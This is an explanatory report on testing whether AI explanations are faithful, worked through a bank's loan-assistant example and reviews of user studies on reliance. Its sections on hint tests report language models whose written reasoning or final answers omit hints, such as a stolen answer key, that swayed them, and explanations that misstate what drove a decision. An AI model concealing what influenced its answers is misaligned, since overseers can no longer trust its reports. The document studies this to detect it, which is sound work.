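| Smallest change that would alter the result | What would have had to be different? | Affected person | The change is impossible, or wouldn't alter the result |
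| Similar past cases | What happened to people like this? | Experienced officer or doctor | The cases are alike in ways that don't matter |
| Cited evidence | Which document supports this? | Anyone with the documents and the time to open them | The passage is genuine but doesn't support the claim |
| A language model's written reasons | Why, in plain words? | Anyone | The reasons sound right but had no effect |

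The usual way to calculate contributions is with Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts from a reference applicant and changes the inputs one at a time until they match the real applicant, recording how far each change moves the estimate. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order of the changes.

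The applicant in the letter pays €900 a month on debts and has been in the job for four months. Suppose the reference applicant pays €500, has been in the job for five years and is otherwise the same. The model gives these corrected estimates:

| Debt repayments | Time in the job | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| €500 | Five years | 85% |
| €500 | Four months | 70% |
| €900 | Five years | 60% |
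| €900 | Four months | 60% |

If the debts change first, they lower the estimate by 25 points and the time in the job then lowers it by 0. If the time in the job changes first, it lowers the estimate by 15 points and the debts then lower it by 10. The Shapley values are therefore

debts: (−25 − 10)/2 = −17.5 points
time in the job: (0 − 15)/2 = −7.5 points.

Shapley values always add up to the whole difference being explained, which is −25 for these two applicants. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the values or use shortcuts to calculate them.

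An applicant who saw the −7.5 might decide to stay in the job longer and apply again. But while the repayments remain at €900, even five years in the job would leave the estimate at 60%. The values also depend on the reference applicant. If that person pays €500 and has also been in the job for four months, the debts account for the whole 10-point difference. The bank should therefore state which reference applicant it used.

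The bank reruns the model with different inputs to find the smallest change that would alter the result. The letter's €500 example is such a change, because it would have moved the application from refusal to a full review. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) counts an explanation of this kind as faithful only if the change it describes alters the model's result. A language model can write that a smaller debt would have changed the result without checking, so the bank has to run the changed application itself.

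When the system uses past cases to explain its output, the bank has to be clear about why the system chose them. Training cases that strongly influenced the output help explain the model. Cases that merely resemble the new one may not have influenced the output, but an officer can still use them to see how loans to similar borrowers turned out. Neither kind includes applicants the bank refused.

Citations need two separate checks. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) describes a tool for each. ALCE scores whether a cited passage supports the statement, and ContextCite traces which parts of the supplied text the model used. A payslip might confirm the salary a model cites even if the salary didn't affect the recommendation.

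### Changing the named factor

The basic test of faithfulness is to alter the factor given in the explanation, rerun the model and see whether the output changes. Brom and Weigang did this by deleting words in order of importance.

The bank should change the named factors together as well as one at a time, because a factor may matter only in combination with another. If the bank changes only the applicant's time in the job, from four months to five years, the estimate stays at 60% and the letter's second reason looks false. But if the repayments also fall to €500, the same change in job time moves the estimate by 15 points.

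Different methods can therefore disagree about the same applicant.

| Method | Effect of the debts | Effect of the time in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Change one fact about the real applicant | −10 | 0 |
| Change one fact about the reference applicant | −25 | −15 |
| Shapley values | −17.5 | −7.5 |

All three rows are correct. The top row is the most useful to the applicant because it shows what each improvement would achieve on its own. With two inputs, the Shapley values are the average of the other two rows. Every method ranks the debts first. The bank can truthfully name time in the job as a lesser reason, as long as it doesn't imply in the letter that more time alone would have been enough. The bank should choose its method before looking at individual cases, so that it can't pick whichever one gives the least awkward reasons.

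The changed application also has to be plausible. If a tester sets the income to zero, the model's output may change because the application as a whole is unusual.

Tests of a language model need repeated runs, because both the answer and the explanation can vary when the input stays the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is not definitive evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a model recommends refusing an application in 16 of 20 runs. After one refusal, a rerun on the same application would not recommend refusal about one time in five. The bank should therefore compare the share of refusals over many runs of each version of the application. The same paper cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make a model's predictions worse, so the bank should measure calibration while the model is producing explanations.

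### Supplying a fact that the model called missing

Rastogi tested a common kind of written reason for rejecting an option, that it lacked some fact. Small open language models chose from several candidates with short profiles to answer questions such as which of two films had the director who died later. Each model then named a candidate it had ruled out and the fact missing from that profile. Rastogi added a sentence supplying the fact and asked again. As a control, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length.

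About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Among the rest, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did for three models with four candidates per question (odds ratio 3.6, interval 1.5 to 8.3). The difference was not significant for three other models, or for the original three with six candidates per question.

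The strongest result came from the six-candidate version, where adding an irrelevant sentence to a profile affected the choice more if the model's explanation had criticized that profile than if it hadn't mentioned it. So if a model's answer changes after an edit, that is weak evidence for the stated reason unless a control edit has less effect. If the stated reason is that an application contains no proof of income, the bank should add a payslip to one copy and an irrelevant document of the same length to another.

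The scoring can also go wrong. In 17% of the responses where this could be determined, an early version of Rastogi's program recorded the model's choice as the candidate it had rejected. The error would have produced six significant results instead of four. A bank that automates these tests should have its staff read a sample of the responses.

### Predicting the model's other decisions

A faithful explanation should also help someone predict how the model will treat similar cases. If the stated reason for a refusal is heavy debt, an applicant with less debt should do better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 language models this way on 7,000 pairs of cases that usually differed in one or two facts. Most came from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and employee turnover.

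Five other language models acted as predictors. Each saw a case and the tested model's answer, then predicted its answer to the other case in the pair, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. The tested models scored between 11% and 37%, so each model's explanations had some predictive value, though much less than perfect explanations would have.

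Most of this value did not depend on the model explaining itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the scores fell by only 2 to 4 points, from an average of roughly 34% to 31%. They take this drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings. If so, that knowledge accounts for a small part of the explanations' usefulness.

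About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the other case wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

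A bank can run this test with its officers as predictors, showing them an application, the recommendation and the reasons, then asking what the model would recommend for a similar applicant. Part of the shortfall may come from random variation in the model's answers, which no explanation could predict. For Qwen3-32B, one of the tested models, even a predictor who always knew its most likely answer would have scored only 78%.

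### What written reasoning leaves out

To test whether a language model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers plant a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account should mention the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

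*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open models, 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. One kind only changed the order of the options, so the main results cover the other five. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each model's reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Answers it moved | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 36% |
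| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 54% |
| A data tag beside the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79% |

The overall rate was 70%, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size did not predict the rate well. DeepSeek-R1 reached 75%, almost twice the 2025 figure, but Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible model updates and a looser standard for acknowledgment. The increase is therefore not good evidence that written reasoning has become more honest.

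Measured faithfulness depends as much on the judge as on the model. When Young used a keyword search backed by a panel of three other language models, the overall rate rose from 70% to 83%, and the rate for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 68% to 99%. A supplier's claim that its model's reasoning is "90% faithful" therefore means little unless the supplier also states which hints and scoring rule it used.

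Officers may see only the model's answer, not the reasoning before it. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had chosen the hinted answer. The words appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55% of cases, in both in 32%, and in neither in 12%. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint, though its reasoning contained the words 93% of the time. The search is crude because words such as "source" or "consistent" can occur for other reasons, but such occurrences are unlikely to explain so large a gap on their own. A bank should therefore keep the full reasoning for its auditors if the supplier provides it.

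Some researchers think hint tests are too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer, without having used it. Mayne and colleagues add that newer models are misled by such hints less often, so the tests detect less as models improve.

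Even so, the test takes little effort and fits the loan assistant well. The bank could add a note to some applications saying that the branch manager favors approval. If the recommendation changes and the explanation doesn't mention the note, officers can't rely on that explanation to reveal improper influences. The bank would have to run the test on its own model and files, because *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that faithfulness varies with the model and the task.

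### Early experiments on decisions

An explanation that passes these tests can still make decisions worse. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that most earlier studies had used an AI that was more accurate than the people it advised, so people could become more accurate just by accepting more of its advice. They instead chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. In their study, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

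On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its corrected confidence figure reached 89%. Those who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that most influenced the AI, reached 88%. Adding explanations to the confidence figure didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects largely canceled out.

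The researchers also tried giving arguments for two answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. A person who doubts the AI still needs to be able to work out the right answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways to make people think harder about explanations. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button. The table shows the results when the AI identified the wrong ingredient.

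| Design | Followed the wrong advice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Decide first, wait or click | 48% | 27% |

Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance, but they still did far worse on these meals than people without an AI. Across all meals, people were almost equally accurate with the two AI designs, at 56% and 57%. The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the explanations. Satisfaction is a poor test of an explanation, because people in the experiment who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

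*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers a reason for the disappointing results. People weigh the effort of checking the advice against the benefit of being right, and many explanations take as much effort to check as the task itself. Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In an easy maze, explanations made little difference to how often people accepted wrong advice, but in harder mazes, people given an explanation accepted it less often. Over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to check and when a right answer paid more.

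The loan officer can easily check "debt repayments of €900, from the credit report" and may discover an error, such as the same loan listed twice. However, the officer can't check whether the applicant will repay in the way one can check a route through a maze, because nothing in the file reveals it. An explanation can therefore help the officer find wrong or missing facts, but it can't help much with predicting defaults by borrowers whose files are accurate and complete.

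### Different tasks, different results

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of support on two tasks, one of which was a visual puzzle where students had to find the missing panel in a pattern. In the first study, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50% but barely changed their confidence. The explanation then made them more confident but not more accurate, with accuracy at 49%.

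In the second study, 100 students in five groups worked on similar puzzles. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Students without the AI averaged 25%, and the four groups with it averaged between 54% and 61%. Each of these four groups saw the AI's output in a different form: a plain answer, a written explanation, a heatmap of the important areas or a probability for each option. Their scores did not differ significantly.

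The third study gave 80 students ten LSAT questions, again with an AI that was right on six.

| Support | Right answers | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and AI's written explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

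The AI's written explanations led to by far the best results. Unlike with the explanations in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, students who saw them both accepted right advice more often and corrected wrong advice more often. These students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written questions, but that on a visual puzzle the reader has to translate the words back into shapes. This fits the idea that explanations help when they are easy to check.

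The AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the LSAT questions. The study therefore compares explanations against badly calibrated probabilities, and well-calibrated ones might have done better. Each group had only 20 students, and the two tasks used different AI models. The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

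*AI, Take the Wheel* reports on a tournament with teams drawn from 23 experienced trivia players. Each team answered a question, then saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, before choosing a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. By the paper's measures, they switched from a right answer to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time, and failed to adopt a right AI answer 3.9% of the time.

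The confidence figures came from 16 different systems and weren't comparable. When the AI and the team disagreed, the figures predicted who was right little better than chance. Explanations affected how teams used the figures. In one case, the players chose an answer with 80% confidence over one with 95% because the explanation for the first cited a clue from the question, and they were right. Explanations that cited specific clues were correlated with a 12% increase in appropriate switching, but they may not have caused it, since questions that are easy to explain may also be easy to answer.

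The players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, although coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were better signs of a right answer. When teams revised an answer, the researchers traced 55% of the decisions to agreement between the AI systems, 4% to explanations and 2% to confidence figures. For a bank, the practical lesson is to tie each reason to a specific item in the file and check that the item supports it.

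### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians mostly want information they can act on. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do about it in their normal work, while the experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians also reported little legal or organizational support for dealing with uncertainty or errors, and explaining an output can't provide that support.

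*Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* asked perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery, to compare three explanation formats. They preferred a decision tree to a probability chart or an example of what would have changed the advice. One said the tree "allows me to construct my own decision making as well".

These preferences come from small groups, and Buçinca and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat them as evidence of better decisions. The preferences are still useful for deciding what to test. A decision tree for the loan assistant could show the officer which facts to check and in what order. But if the tree only approximates the model, the bank would have to check how often their outputs differ.

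### A test plan for the loan assistant

The bank should test faithfulness first, because a false explanation could still win a contest of persuasion. It can then compare three screens with its own officers:

- the recommendation alone
- the recommendation with the band and its printed definition
- the recommendation with the band, the definition and the explanation.

The officers would judge past applications with known outcomes that were not used to fit the model or its correction. The files should include everything an officer would normally have, such as interview notes, since otherwise officers have nothing to add. Each officer would see different files on each screen, and the bank would rotate the files and the order of the screens so that no screen gets the easy cases.

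A set of 21 files could contain 12 from the high band, where 10 borrowers repaid, and nine from the low band, where five repaid. These repayment rates are close to the true rates for each band. If the bank added extra defaults to make the test more informative, the "85%" on the label would no longer be accurate for the test files, and officers who trusted it would look worse than they are. The medium band needs its own test because its recommendation is a full review.

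With 30 officers, each screen produces 630 decisions. The recommendation is right in 420 of them and wrong in 210, where it was to approve a borrower who defaulted (60) or refuse one who repaid (150). The table shows invented results, including two possible results for the explanation. The last column uses the bank's usual stakes.

| Screen | Wrong advice accepted (of 210) | Right advice rejected (of 420) | Result in units |
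|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 155 | 75 | +60 |
| With band | 177 | 42 | +87 |
| With band and explanation, outcome A | 192 | 21 | +105 |
| With band and explanation, outcome B | 162 | 42 | +126 |
| Following every recommendation | 210 | 0 | +120 |

In outcome A, the bank earns more with the explanation than with the band alone, but only because officers accept more recommendations, both right and wrong. It still earns less than it would if officers followed every recommendation. In outcome B, officers accept fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, and the bank earns more than it would if they followed every recommendation. Only outcome B is evidence that the explanation helps officers tell good advice from bad. Outcome A would still score higher on how often officers agree with the system, which Raees and Papangelis list among the common measures.

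Error counts alone can mislead, as in the earlier comparison of two officers, so the plan compares screens on the same kinds of file and includes the result in units.

Thirty officers may be too few. A test of that size would reliably detect a difference of about 12 percentage points in the share of wrong advice that officers accept, but outcome B differs from the band alone by only 7 points. Detecting a 7-point difference would take about 70 officers, and more once the bank accounts for several officers judging the same files. A small bank could treat its own test as a check for serious harm and pool its results with other banks that use the same system.

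The bank should also record the time per file, because an explanation that works only when officers spend ten minutes on it won't help an officer with forty files to review. The bank can ask officers which screen they liked, but it shouldn't choose the screen based on their answers.

A few separate files should contain planted mistakes, such as a salary of €4,000 where the payslip shows €2,000. The bank would compare how many of these mistakes officers catch on each screen. If the explanation doesn't help them find a wrong salary, it is unlikely to help with anything harder to check.
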